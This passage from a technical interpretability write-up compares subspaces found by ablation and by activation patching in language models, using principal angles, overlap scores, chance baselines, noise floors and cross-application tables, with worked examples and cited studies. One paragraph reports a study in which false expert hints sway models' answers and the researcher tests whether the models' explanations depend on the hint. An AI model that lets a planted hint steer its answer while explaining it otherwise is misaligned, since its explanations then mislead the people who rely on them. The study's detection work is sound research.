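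For example, a state might have three coordinates, the first of which carries subject number. An ablation search returns the span of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a patching search returns the span of (1, 0.6, 0.8) and (3, 0.6, 0.8). The patching basis is not orthogonal, so we subtract twice its first vector from its second, which gives (1, −0.6, −0.8), a vector orthogonal to the first. Dividing both by their length, √2, completes step 1. AᵀB has the rows (0.707, 0.707) and (0.424, −0.424). Its singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the angles are 0° and 53°.

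The two subspaces therefore share the direction for subject number exactly, although no entry of AᵀB is above 0.707. Comparing the basis vectors one by one would have missed this shared direction, and the basis that a search returns is arbitrary.

Skipping step 1 in this example would give a largest singular value of 3.25. Clamping that value to 1 would hide the mistake, but checking before step 4 that no singular value exceeds 1 by more than rounding error would catch it.

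The same decomposition shows which directions match. If AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, then the first columns of AU and BV are the closest pair of directions, the second columns are the next pair, and so on. In the example, both first columns are (1, 0, 0), up to sign. A researcher can then ablate or patch the shared direction separately from the rest.

### Summarising the angles in one number

Studies usually report a single number. *Arithmetic in the Wild* averages the cosines, and *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* averages the angles. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, average the squared cosines, which gives the overlap score:

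overlap(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / min(m, n)

Here ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB, so the score can be computed without the singular values. In the example, the score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.18)/2 = 0.68. Other common choices are the largest angle and the Grassmann distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared angles in radians.

The overlap score has the most direct interpretation. For a single direction v and a subspace B, it equals ‖Bᵀv‖²/‖v‖², the share of v's squared length that lies inside B. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports this share as "coverage" for a sentiment direction and the span of eight emotion directions. For two subspaces, the overlap score is the average coverage of the smaller subspace's basis vectors by the larger subspace.

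No summary is safe on its own, as four simple cases show:

| Case | Mean cosine | Overlap score | Largest angle | Grassmann distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above (0° and 53°) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 53° | 0.93 |
| Two planes with both angles at 34° | 0.82 | 0.68 | 34° | 0.85 |
| A single direction inside an eight-dimensional subspace | 1 | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| Two eight-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal | 0.13 | 0.13 | 90° | 4.16 |

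The first two cases have the same overlap score, but only the subspaces in the first case share a direction. The second case is still the closer match when measured by the largest angle or the Grassmann distance.

In the third case, every summary shows perfect agreement although the larger subspace has seven more directions. If one of them carries tense, ablating the larger subspace will destroy tense as well as number. Dividing ‖AᵀB‖² by m and by n separately fixes this. Here that gives 1 and 0.125, so the larger subspace contains the single direction, but that direction accounts for only an eighth of the larger subspace.

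The fourth case is roughly what the theory predicts if each search needs one direction but the researcher asks for eight. If the researcher had asked for one direction, the overlap score would have been 1. Each pair of unused directions also adds to the Grassmann distance, so the two subspaces seem further apart as the researcher asks for more dimensions.

Such padding is likely in practice. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tried every subspace size up to 8 or 16 dimensions and kept the one with the best IIA, which was usually the largest. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) trained DAS with one, two and three dimensions on short movie reviews. Patching one dimension reversed the model's prediction in every test case, while patching two or three reversed it in 95.5%, so the extra dimensions did not help.

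One remedy is to increase the dimension step by step and stop once the effect no longer improves. Another is to compare only the directions that a method uses, as Diego-Simón and colleagues did. They trained linear probes on Llama3-8B to read out relations such as "left of" or "greater than". Each probe had 512 dimensions by default, but about 32 gave most of its accuracy, so comparing all 512 would mostly have compared directions the probes hardly needed. They therefore mapped only the relation vectors, one per relation, back into the model's state space and computed the overlap scores of their spans. The subspaces for five kinds of content were largely disjoint, except for a clear overlap between spatial layouts and the order of numerical variables.

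### The chance level

Two random subspaces are not exactly orthogonal, and the expected overlap score is easy to derive. Take a random unit vector in d dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. If we choose the axes so that B spans the first n of them, the coverage of the vector by B averages n/d. A random m-dimensional subspace has m such basis vectors, so ‖AᵀB‖² averages mn/d. Dividing by the smaller of m and n gives

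expected overlap = max(m, n)/d

For two 16-dimensional subspaces of a state with 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B, this is 0.004. The largest cosine is much higher. The entries of AᵀB behave almost like independent normal variables with standard deviation 1/√d, and for large matrices of this kind the largest singular value is about (√m + √n)/√d. This formula gives 0.125 here, but the average for a matrix this small is slightly lower, near 0.12. So two unrelated subspaces will typically contain a pair of directions, one from each, about 83° apart.

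The mean cosine at chance is about 0.05, since averaging the cosines without squaring them gives small values more weight. Readers need to know which measure a study used, because a reported similarity of 0.05 is at chance if it is a mean cosine but about 13 times chance if it is an overlap score.

The chance level also rises with the size of the larger subspace. The 256-dimensional entailment subspace that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT's 768-dimensional state has an expected overlap of 0.33 with a random subspace of the same size or smaller. If m + n is greater than d, the two subspaces must share at least m + n − d directions, so two 40-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional attention head always share at least 16.

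Beating chance is a very weak result, however, because almost any two searches on the same activations will beat it. A model's states do not spread evenly over all their dimensions, and methods that learn from those states tend to return the directions in which the states vary. *Arithmetic in the Wild* built this tendency into its training by initialising the DAS subspaces inside the span of the leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance), using enough of them to explain at least 90% of the variance. If that took 200 components, two random 16-dimensional subspaces of their span would have an expected overlap of 0.08, twenty times the figure for the whole space.

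The output gradient that ablation and patching share can raise the overlap further, as the theory showed.

A stricter control is to train the same method on another variable at the same site. For the agreement task, one could train a patching subspace for tense and compare it with the ablation-found subspace for number. If these two overlap as much as the two number subspaces do, the overlap is not specific to number.

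### The noise floor

The overlap expected by chance marks the low end of the scale. To find the high end, a researcher can refit each objective with a new seed and new data and measure how much its subspaces overlap. An overlap of 0.5 between the ablation-found and patching-found subspaces would be strong evidence of a difference if refits of each overlap at 0.95, but no evidence if refits also overlap at 0.5.

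*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) shows how much this can change the interpretation. Kuli studied Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. He computed a direction for each emotion by subtracting the average state on neutral recordings from the average state on recordings of that emotion, then repeated this separately for two halves of the ten speakers. At layer 24, the two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and anger had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60 with each other, and happiness had a cosine of 0.59 with surprise. The gap was much larger for sadness, where the cosine between the two sadness directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine between sadness and any other emotion.

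The cosine of 0.60 between the anger and surprise directions is almost 40 times the typical value for random directions in a state with 4,096 entries. It is also close to 0.65, the cosine between refits of the anger direction, so the two directions are nearly as close as they could be, given the noise. We can estimate their true cosine if we assume that each fitted direction is the true direction plus an independent random error. The cosine between fits of two different directions is then the true cosine times √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between refits of each. If the surprise direction is about as reproducible as the anger direction, the true cosine is about 0.60/0.65 = 0.92.

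That does not make anger and surprise the same variable, since a linear probe on the same layer distinguished them with 87.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Both directions are measured from the neutral average, so both include whatever separates emotional speech in general from neutral speech. When Kuli removed the main direction that the four emotions share, the cosine between anger and happiness fell from 0.69 to −0.56. Researchers comparing two differences of means should therefore check how much of the agreement comes from a common reference point.

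Kuli's experiment also shows that the data used for the refit matters. When he built all the directions from the same ten speakers, different emotions looked more similar, and he attributes about a third of that apparent similarity to the shared voices. For subject-verb agreement, the equivalent precaution is using different nouns, verbs and templates in the two samples. A refit with a new seed but the same sentences measures only the randomness of the optimisation. But a direction fitted to half the data is noisier than one fitted to all of it, so a split-half comparison overstates the noise in the final result.

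For DAS, refits could disagree even with unlimited data, because their unused directions could differ. If two eight-dimensional refits share only one direction, 0.13 is the highest overlap score one can expect between an ablation-found and a patching-found subspace.

With several fits of each objective, the comparison can be made with a permutation test. Five ablation fits and five patching fits give 10 pairs within each group and 25 pairs across the groups. If the objectives find the same subspace, the labels are interchangeable, and the gap between the within-group and cross-group averages should be similar to the gap for any other division of the ten fits into two groups of five. There are 126 such divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. The test only assesses whether there is a real difference, not how large it is, so with precise fits even the small systematic tilt that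 the theory predicts would be significant.

### Angles depend on the inner product

All of these numbers depend on the choice of the ordinary inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products. A network can compute the same function in other coordinates where the angles are different.

Attention heads are the clearest case. A head computes how much one token attends to another from the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. If we divide the second coordinate of every query by 3 and multiply the second coordinate of every key by 3, all the attention scores stay the same. But the query directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were orthogonal, become (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3), which have a cosine of 0.8.

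In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use examples like this to argue that researchers should state which changes of coordinates leave their claims intact. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve all angles. A general invertible linear map preserves only the dimension of each subspace and how the subspaces intersect. So if two subspaces coincide, or one contains the other, that remains true in any coordinates, but a 30° angle between two subspaces can change with the coordinates. They conclude that, at query and key sites, an angle based on a fixed inner product is not a property of the function that the model computes.

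The argument is weaker for the residual stream, the running state to which each layer adds its output and where most studies in this field intervene. Rescaling queries against keys does not change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject angles there or to think that the ordinary inner product is the right one.

Yao and colleagues also argue that the two vectors in a comparison are different kinds of object. A difference of means is a displacement from one state to another, while probe weights are a rule for reading a number off a state. A program stores both as lists of d numbers, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates. If the state h becomes Sh, a displacement v becomes Sv, while probe weights w must become S⁻ᵀw (S⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of S) to give the same reading as before.

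Suppose the displacement and the probe weights are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If we divide the second coordinate by 3, the displacement becomes (1, 1/3), and the probe weights must become (1, 3) to compensate. The cosine is now 0.6, although the probe's reading of the displacement is still 2. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probe weights into displacements respects every change of coordinates unless one also fixes an inner product. The cosine between a probe and a difference of means, which many papers report, therefore depends on the choice of inner product.

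Ablation and patching run into the same problem because they use each direction p both to read a coordinate of the state, as pᵀh, and to write to the state, by adding a multiple of p. In the two-coordinate example from the theory, the displacement was Δ = (1, 0) and the output gradient, which acts as a reading rule, was w = (1, 1). The best patching direction was their bisector at 22.5°, with an effect of 1.21. If we divide the second coordinate by 3, Δ stays the same but w becomes (1, 3), so the bisector moves to 36° and its effect rises to 2.08. In the original coordinates, this new patch would read along one direction (14°) and write along another (65°), which no orthogonal projection can do. The choice of coordinates therefore affects which intervention the search returns, as well as the angle a researcher measures afterwards.

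Mean ablation would also select the 36° direction, so the two searches would still agree after the change, although on a different direction. Comparisons that involve only a small angle are less reliable. A sensible check is to repeat the whole analysis, including the noise floor, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. If the cross-method overlap matches the overlap between refits in both versions, the conclusion doesn't depend on the scaling.

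One alternative inner product is especially useful. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, then

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

is the correlation between the coordinates of the state along a and b. For whole subspaces, the corresponding singular values are the canonical correlations. These test the looser claim that two subspaces carry the same values. Two orthogonal copies of subject number have a cosine of 0 but a correlation of 1. The data must contain other variation for this to work, because if subject number is the only thing that varies, every direction that responds to it at all has a correlation of 1 or −1 with every other.

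### Sentiment directions from five methods

Tigges and colleagues reported an early set of cosines between a patching-found direction and its alternatives. They looked for a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, at the adjective in reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it". Besides DAS, they used a difference of means, logistic regression, the first principal component, and the line between two k-means cluster centres. None of these four methods uses the model's output.

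| Method | Cosine with DAS | Squared cosine | Angle to DAS | Cosine with difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.871 | 0.76 | 29° | 0.991 |
| Difference of means | 0.869 | 0.76 | 30° | 1 |
| First principal component | 0.799 | 0.64 | 37° | 0.946 |
| k-means | 0.726 | 0.53 | 43° | 0.831 |
| Random direction | 0.024 | 0.001 | 89° | 0.005 |

Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods all give noisy approximations of a single direction. A later version of the work, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), reaches the same conclusion for the larger model Pythia-2.8b. The cosines are far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2 small typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

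Noise is not the only explanation for the differences, though. The difference of means and logistic regression agree almost perfectly with each other, and DAS is about 30° away from both. The theory predicts a tilt of this kind towards the output gradient, especially for the version of DAS that Tigges and colleagues used, which maximises the average change in the output directly. The tilt would then be systematic, and DAS would show it in every run even if the model had exactly one sentiment variable. (The first-order formula is less accurate in early layers, so this is a plausible reading and no more.)

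Refitting could show whether the 30° angle comes from noise or a systematic difference. If the difference of means has almost no noise and noise in DAS alone explains the cosine of 0.87, two DAS runs should have a cosine of about 0.87² = 0.76 with each other. If their cosine were 0.99 instead, nearly all of the 30° would be systematic.

An angle of this size may matter for behaviour. In Pythia-1.4b, patching the DAS direction reversed the verdict in all of the toy reviews, while patching the directions from the other four methods reversed it in 73% to 86%. The cosines come from GPT-2 small, so they can't be matched with these scores. The comparison also lacks an ablation-found direction, because Tigges and colleagues used ablation only to measure the importance of directions they already had.

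### DAS subspaces across tasks

*Arithmetic in the Wild* compared whole DAS subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums such as 6+8. For each of the four tasks, separate DAS runs at the final token searched for subspaces encoding the input (August), the offset (six) and the output (February). If the model uses one addition mechanism for all four tasks, the subspaces for the same variable should overlap across tasks, even though each run used data from only one task.

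The output subspaces overlapped around layers 16 to 20, where their mean cosine rose far above a baseline of 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. The subspaces for the input and the offset also overlapped well above chance just before the layer 18 MLP, which combines the input and the offset. The subspaces had 8 to 16 dimensions, and the mean cosine expected by chance at those sizes is roughly 0.04 to 0.06.

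As explained above, a random baseline is too easy to beat, particularly when training starts from the leading principal components. The profile across layers is more convincing, because a bias from the initialisation would probably raise the overlap in many layers. Instead, the overlap peaked in the layers where IIA also indicated that the model computes the answer. The evidence is weakest for the inputs to plain addition, where DAS reached an IIA of only 61.7% for the first number and 63.8% for the second, compared with at least 93% for the inputs in the other tasks. Those two subspaces may therefore not capture their variables well.

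The study also identified some of what the subspaces share, which a mean cosine cannot show. It trained probes on the addition task to read out periodic functions of the sum, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and measured how much of each probe lay inside each DAS subspace. The subspaces for months and weekdays overlapped mainly with the probes for periods up to 10. Only the addition subspace overlapped substantially with period 100, and addition was the one task with sums above 100. Two subspaces can share some components of a variable and differ in others because their training data covered different ranges. An ablation search and a patching search on different prompts could find different subspaces for the same reason.

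The study also compared tasks by neuron. For each neuron in the MLP of layer 18, it computed the fraction of the neuron's output vector's length that lies in a task's output subspace (the square root of the coverage). Across neurons, the fractions for any two tasks had a correlation of at least 0.70. With a cutoff of 0.4, chosen by eye, 28 neurons counted as writing into the addition subspace, and they included all but one of the neurons for the other tasks. A fraction of 0.4 puts only 16% of the squared length inside the subspace, though the typical fraction for a random vector would be about 0.06.

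Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left it at 86%. The neurons identified using the patching-found subspace were therefore also important under ablation, which is some evidence that the two methods agree. However, removing the neurons is not the same as removing the subspace, because other parts of the model may also write to it.

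Finally, *Arithmetic in the Wild* patched between tasks. Inserting the state from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, since the fourteenth month is the second month of the next year. At layer 18, these patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks, and for months they were about as accurate as the unpatched model. Patching from a question about months into a sum gave the expected number over 60% of the time, if answers exactly 100 too large are also counted. The patches even distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. The weekday results fit only under the additional assumption that Monday counts as 5.

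These patches replaced the union of the two tasks' subspaces, so they could succeed even if the subspaces did not overlap. Suppose the model writes the sum into two orthogonal subspaces on both kinds of prompt, and later layers use one for addition and the other for months. Patching both subspaces would then work in either direction, even though their overlap score is zero. On a question about months, patching only the addition subspace would fail, and patching only the months subspace would succeed.

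## Transfer to the other intervention, to held-out prompts and to new counterfactuals

Angles compare two subspaces without running the model again, so they can't show whether the subspaces affect its behaviour in the same way. Two orthogonal subspaces may both encode subject number and control the verb equally well, while two subspaces separated by a small angle may differ in a direction that strongly affects the network. Cross-application tests this more directly by using each subspace in the intervention that found the other. If the ablation-found subspace A and the patching-found subspace B have the same effect, patching A should transfer the behaviour and ablating B should destroy it.

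### The cross-application table

The test needs four measurements at the same site and on the same base sentences: ablating A, ablating B, patching A and patching B. Dividing each crossed effect by the effect of the subspace trained for that intervention puts the two on a common scale:

patching score of A = (effect of patching A) / (effect of patching B)

ablation score of B = (effect of ablating B) / (effect of ablating A)

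All four effects should be measured on prompts that neither search used. Otherwise, overfitting inflates the two denominators and makes the subspaces look less alike than they are.

In the two-coordinate example from the theory, A is the zero-ablation direction at 60.5° and B is the patching direction at 22.5°. The effects are changes in z, the log odds of "are" over "is":

| Direction | Effect of zero ablation | Effect of patching |
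|---|---|---|
| A, found by zero ablation | 2.71 (100%) | 0.67 (56%) |
| B, found by patching | 1.60 (59%) | 1.21 (100%) |
| Random direction, on average | 1.25 (46%) | 0.50 (41%) |

These differences would not show up in accuracy. The base sentence starts at z = −0.5, so any effect above 0.5 changes the answer from "is" to "are". All four effects are larger than 0.5, so a study that counted flipped answers would report 100% in every cell.

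The random direction does well here only because the state has two coordinates. First-order effects add over orthogonal directions, so a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional state has on average k/d of the whole-state effect. This is half for one dimension out of two, and about 1% for eight out of 768. Subtracting the random effect from both the numerator and the denominator gives a corrected score of 24% for both A and B. (In two dimensions the corrected score is always the cosine of twice the angle between the directions, here cos 76°.) If the same two coordinates were part of a 768-entry state, the corrected scores would stay close to 56% and 59%.

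Recording how far each intervention moves the state helps explain its score. Patching moves the state by 0.92 along B but only 0.49 along A. The effect per unit of movement is 1.31 for B and 1.36 for A, so the network responds slightly more strongly to A. A has the lower patching score only because the two sentences differ less along it. A low score despite a large movement would mean that the direction has little effect on later layers.

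### Stricter controls than a random subspace

Random subspaces of equal dimension are the minimum control. Removing them can do real damage when the dimension is large, so a high ablation score for B means little if B is large. In *Refit the Probe*, the erasure on one task reached its limit of 100 directions in a layer only 128 wide, and removing 100 random directions was also destructive. Removing even 32 random directions reduced performance in two older types of recurrent network, by 28% in an LSTM and 14% in a GRU.

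A random direction also lacks what any fitted direction picks up from the data. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)". The hint raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction that carries the hint while the model explains its answer, and tested whether the explanation depends on that direction.

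In the model with the largest effect, the fitted direction predicted the hint with an R² of 0.95. Intervening along it had a clearly larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matched geometry, for all three seeds. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect while changing the state by a similar amount. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the hint named. A fourth model passed one of the tests with scrambled labels, but the true and scrambled directions moved its state by different amounts, so the result is ambiguous.

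The same control would work for comparing A and B. A researcher could shuffle the labels "singular" and "plural", rerun both searches, and add the two new subspaces to the table as extra rows. If a subspace found with shuffled labels reaches a patching score of 50%, a score of 56% for A is weak evidence that A carries subject number.

Transfer scores need a noise floor, as angles did. Two patching fits on different nouns will not have exactly the same effect on new sentences. If the second fit has only 80% of the effect of the first, a patching score of 75% for A is close to the best we could expect.

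### What the pattern of failures suggests

High scores for both subspaces support the claim that A and B have the same effect on the tested prompts, but they don't establish that the network uses either one in its own computation. In the theory's example of a dormant direction, patching and mean ablation selected the same 45° direction, although replacing the whole state had no effect.

If both scores are well above the controls but well below 100%, a single variable may still explain the result. In the example, the gap comes entirely from using zero as the replacement value, and both scores would rise to 100% with mean ablation. Repeating the table's measurements with mean ablation is therefore an easy way to check whether partial agreement has this cause.

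Transfer can also fail in only one direction. If patching A fails but ablating B works, A probably contains something that the behaviour needs but that is the same in the base and source prompts, such as a constant or the tense of the verb. To distinguish these two possibilities, one can patch A between sentences that differ in tense and check whether "is" becomes "was", which would show that A carries tense.

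In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found failures of this kind for whole attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An ablation screen selected heads whose removal damaged one type of task more than the others. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the five heads selected for clock arithmetic lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's own activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

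Quirke then patched this head's activation from a question about adding times into one about subtracting them. The log probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the source and target questions used the same operation. The head therefore seems to have carried over general features of the source prompt rather than addition itself. None of the roughly eight combinations of model and task tested with the full set of controls showed a clean transfer of the operation.

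The method can detect transfer in some settings. It recovered vectors already known to carry a task when added to prompts that didn't specify the task. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, it found a transferable state for one of three seeds. Neither setting involved attention heads in a large model overriding an explicit request, so the method may be less sensitive there.

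In the opposite one-sided failure, patching A works but ablating B doesn't. Redundancy is a natural explanation. Suppose a layer holds two copies of subject number, and changing either copy is enough to flip the verb. If the ablation search found both copies and the patching search found only one, patching A would transfer the behaviour, but ablating B would leave a copy intact. Khemais derived a similar pattern from the difference between a component's contrast and its level, and notes that it would look like an anomaly to someone who ran only one of the two interventions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns more generally against treating a successful patch as proof of having found the mechanism, because other pathways may be equally sufficient. It recommends also corrupting the component in a clean run. Ablating B is a similar check, and ablating B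 together with other candidate copies is a stronger one.

The case for two different variables is strongest if neither subspace works in the other intervention. A would then contain something the behaviour needs but patching can't transfer, and B would contain something that can redirect the behaviour but isn't necessary for it. Before accepting this, a researcher should check that refits of A and B reproduce their own effects on new prompts, since two overfitted subspaces would give the same result.

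### Carrying content and being needed

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, turned the difference between the two interventions into a single number for each component. They took the output of one attention or MLP block at the last token and either replaced it with the output from another prompt or set it to zero. Y is the log odds of the correct answer over a wrong one. The two effects are

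S_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var Y)

S_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var Y)

and the contrast is δ = S_swap − S_zero. A positive δ means that the wrong content does more harm than no content, which they take as a sign that the component carries content. A negative δ means that the computation depends more on the component being there at all.

In GPT-2 small, the clearest case was the first MLP on factual questions. The model completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the MLP's output with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the right answer fell from first place to 95th. Across 500 pairs, swapping the output had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it, with a δ of 0.103. The contrast method ranked this MLP first of the model's 24 blocks. Zero ablation ranked it ninth and two other standard methods ranked it 11th and 13th, so a search based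 on deletion could easily have missed it.

They also varied what the two prompts had in common to find out which content the swap transfers. For the first MLP, S_swap was 0.214 when both the subject and the relation differed, 0.172 when the prompts shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation, such as "is a citizen of". This MLP therefore mainly carries the relation. For the attention block in layer 9, S_swap instead fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject and hardly changed when they shared a relation. A researcher could apply the same test to A and B. If the patching effect of A disappears when the two sentences share a tense, and the effect of B disappears when they share a grammatical number, the subspaces carry different variables.

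The sign of δ needs some care, as a linear case shows. Suppose a component simply adds a number a to Y. Swapping in the value from a random prompt changes Y by the difference between two independent draws of a, which has a mean square of 2 Var(a). Zeroing changes Y by a itself, with a mean square of Var(a) + (mean of a)². So δ is positive only if the variance of a exceeds the square of its mean. (Guo and colleagues prove a more general result of this form, in which δ depends on a content term minus a term for everything else the component supplies.)

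If a is 3 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, the component carries subject number perfectly, but its variance is 1 and its squared mean is 4. Swapping then has a mean squared effect of 2 and zeroing has one of 5, so δ is negative. Subtracting 2 from both values makes δ positive without changing what the component carries. A component can therefore carry content and still have a negative δ, which in such cases mostly reflects how far the component's usual values are from zero. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but in the linear case its mean squared effect is exactly half that of swapping, so the contrast would be positive for every component that varies.

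### A subspace that works under both interventions

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines, tested a single subspace with both ablation and patching. The researchers gave the model prose with a fixed line width, which it can follow only by tracking how many characters the current line has. They averaged the activations after an early layer separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these 150 averages, which form a twisting curve within those six dimensions.

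The ablation test set the component in the leading dimensions to zero at one early layer and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from ablating a random subspace of the same size. The damage was large only when the correct next token was a line break. Predictions of ordinary words, which need most of the same mechanisms, were barely affected.

For the other test, Gurnee and colleagues used a text with 50-character lines whose last line ended in "called" after 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more characters, including the space before it, so the model should break the line. They replaced the count by subtracting the average activation for the original count and adding the average for another count. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

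This is good evidence that one subspace can be both needed and able to transfer a value, even though the researchers found it from averages, without optimising for either intervention. However, the two tests were not quite parallel, because the ablation covered one layer and many texts, while the replacement covered three adjacent layers and the last two tokens of one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that a subspace found in this way may hold other features, though they consider this less likely here because the character count is active on almost every token.

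Inserting an average rather than the state from a single source run cancels out most incidental features of individual texts, but not features that always accompany a certain count. A line can only reach 120 characters in a text with lines at least that wide, so the average for a count of 120 may also carry information about line width. Distinguishing the two requires texts in which count and width vary separately.

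### Three kinds of held-out test

The least demanding held-out test uses new sentences from the training templates. If A and B were found using sentences about authors and teachers, the researcher tests them on sentences about farmers and pilots. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues did this for one task with a private test set whose names and objects do not appear in the public data. A subspace that fails is probably fitted to particular words, but one that passes may still depend on the template, for example if the word after the subject is always "near".

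New wordings and new tasks address that problem. For example, *MIB* phrases each arithmetic problem in six ways. For agreement, one could move from "The author near the senators" to questions ("Is the author near the senators …") or relative clauses. If A still works and B doesn't, B may capture only how the model represents number in one kind of sentence. But token positions also change with the wording, so a failure may mean that the variable is at another position rather than in a different subspace.

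Neither kind of test helps if the new prompts have the same confound as the old ones. Suppose a state has two coordinates, one for the number of the subject and one for the number of the latest noun, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The network uses only the subject, so z is equal to the first coordinate. In the training sentences the two nouns always agree in number. One search returns the subject direction (1, 0), and the other returns the mixed direction (0.71, 0.71), 45° away. Patching has the following effects on z:

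| What changes between base and source | Base state | Source state | Effect of the subject direction | Effect of the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nouns, which agree (training pairs) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Only the subject | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| Only the latest noun | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both nouns, in opposite directions | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |

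On the training pairs, both directions raise z from −1 to 1. Testing more sentences whose nouns agree in number would not distinguish them, and neither would cross-application, because mean ablation along either direction moves z from −1 to 0. Sentences whose nouns can differ in number do distinguish them. When "The author near the senators" is patched from "The authors near the senator", the subject direction still changes the verb, but the mixed direction has no effect. When only the latest noun changes, the mixed direction moves z even though the correct verb stays the same.

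Including such pairs in training can also prevent the problem. If the latest noun's number varies independently of the subject's, its contribution to the average difference between source and base cancels out, and the search for the largest average effect returns the subject direction exactly.

*MIB* removes a similar confound in multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues suppose that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Say the base and source questions both have options A to D, with the right answer fourth in the base and second in the source. Patching either the position or the letter from the source should then give "B". If the source uses the letters K to N instead, patching the position should still give "B", but patching the letter should give "L".

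Their addition task goes further because the expected output can be an answer that neither prompt would produce. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so a one carries to the tens, while nothing carries in 30 + 47. Patching only the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. A subspace that merely copies the second sum's answer would give 77.

### How the choice of pairs defines the variable

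Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) show in *In-Context Algebra* how strongly the choice of counterfactual pairs can affect a DAS subspace. They trained a small transformer on products in finite groups. In a group, the product of any two elements is also in the group. Each training sequence lists facts such as "pf = a" and ends with an incomplete one, such as "pe =". The letters stand for different elements in each sequence, so the model has to work out the answer from the earlier facts.

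Several strategies can give the same answer. With 200 facts in a sequence, the model could solve about 90% of the queries by copying a fact that had already appeared, so Todd and colleagues built sequences that each leave only one strategy available. They found a similar confound in an attention head that copies answers from facts with the factors reversed ("ef = a" for "fe ="). The head's top prediction was right 97% of the time in cyclic groups, where the order of the factors never matters, but only 32.5% of the time in dihedral groups, where the order can matter. In the dihedral groups, the prediction still matched the token that the head attended to in 97% of cases. The head copies whatever it attends to, but tests on cyclic groups alone would have suggested that it computes products.

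In another strategy, the model collects the letters in the same group as the query and eliminates those that earlier facts rule out. For example, if "pf = a" has appeared, then "pe" can't be a, because multiplying p by two different elements never gives the same result. If the candidates are a, b and c, and earlier facts exclude a and b, the answer is c. Todd and colleagues used DAS to search for one subspace that carries the set of candidates and another that carries the set of excluded letters. Patching the second subspace should combine the source's exclusions with the base's candidates, so if the source excludes b and c, the answer should change from c to a.

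A 16-dimensional subspace for the candidates reached 99.9% accuracy, or 97.5% when the training pairs included facts with the identity element (the element that leaves the others unchanged, like 1 in multiplication). The subspace for the excluded letters stayed at about 75% even after long training. In 99.9% of its failures, one of the sequences ended in an identity fact or the patch would have created one. When Todd and colleagues left such pairs out, accuracy quickly became nearly perfect.

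They conclude that the model solves identity facts by a separate mechanism. Other evidence supports this, since identity facts form a separate cluster in the activations, and 71.1% of the held-out sequences did not involve the identity, which is close to where accuracy had stalled. But almost all the failures involved the identity, so the old subspace would also have scored close to 100% on the remaining pairs, and the higher score need not mean that the new subspace is better. The change mainly shows that the model uses the variable "the set of excluded letters" on only some inputs.

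Both searches, and all four cells of the table, should use the same types of input. If an ablation search included identity facts and a patching search left them out, the ablation-found subspace A might include directions that the identity mechanism depends on, while the patching-found subspace B would not. Patching A on ordinary facts could then work while ablating B left the identity facts intact, and the table would show a difference caused by the prompts.

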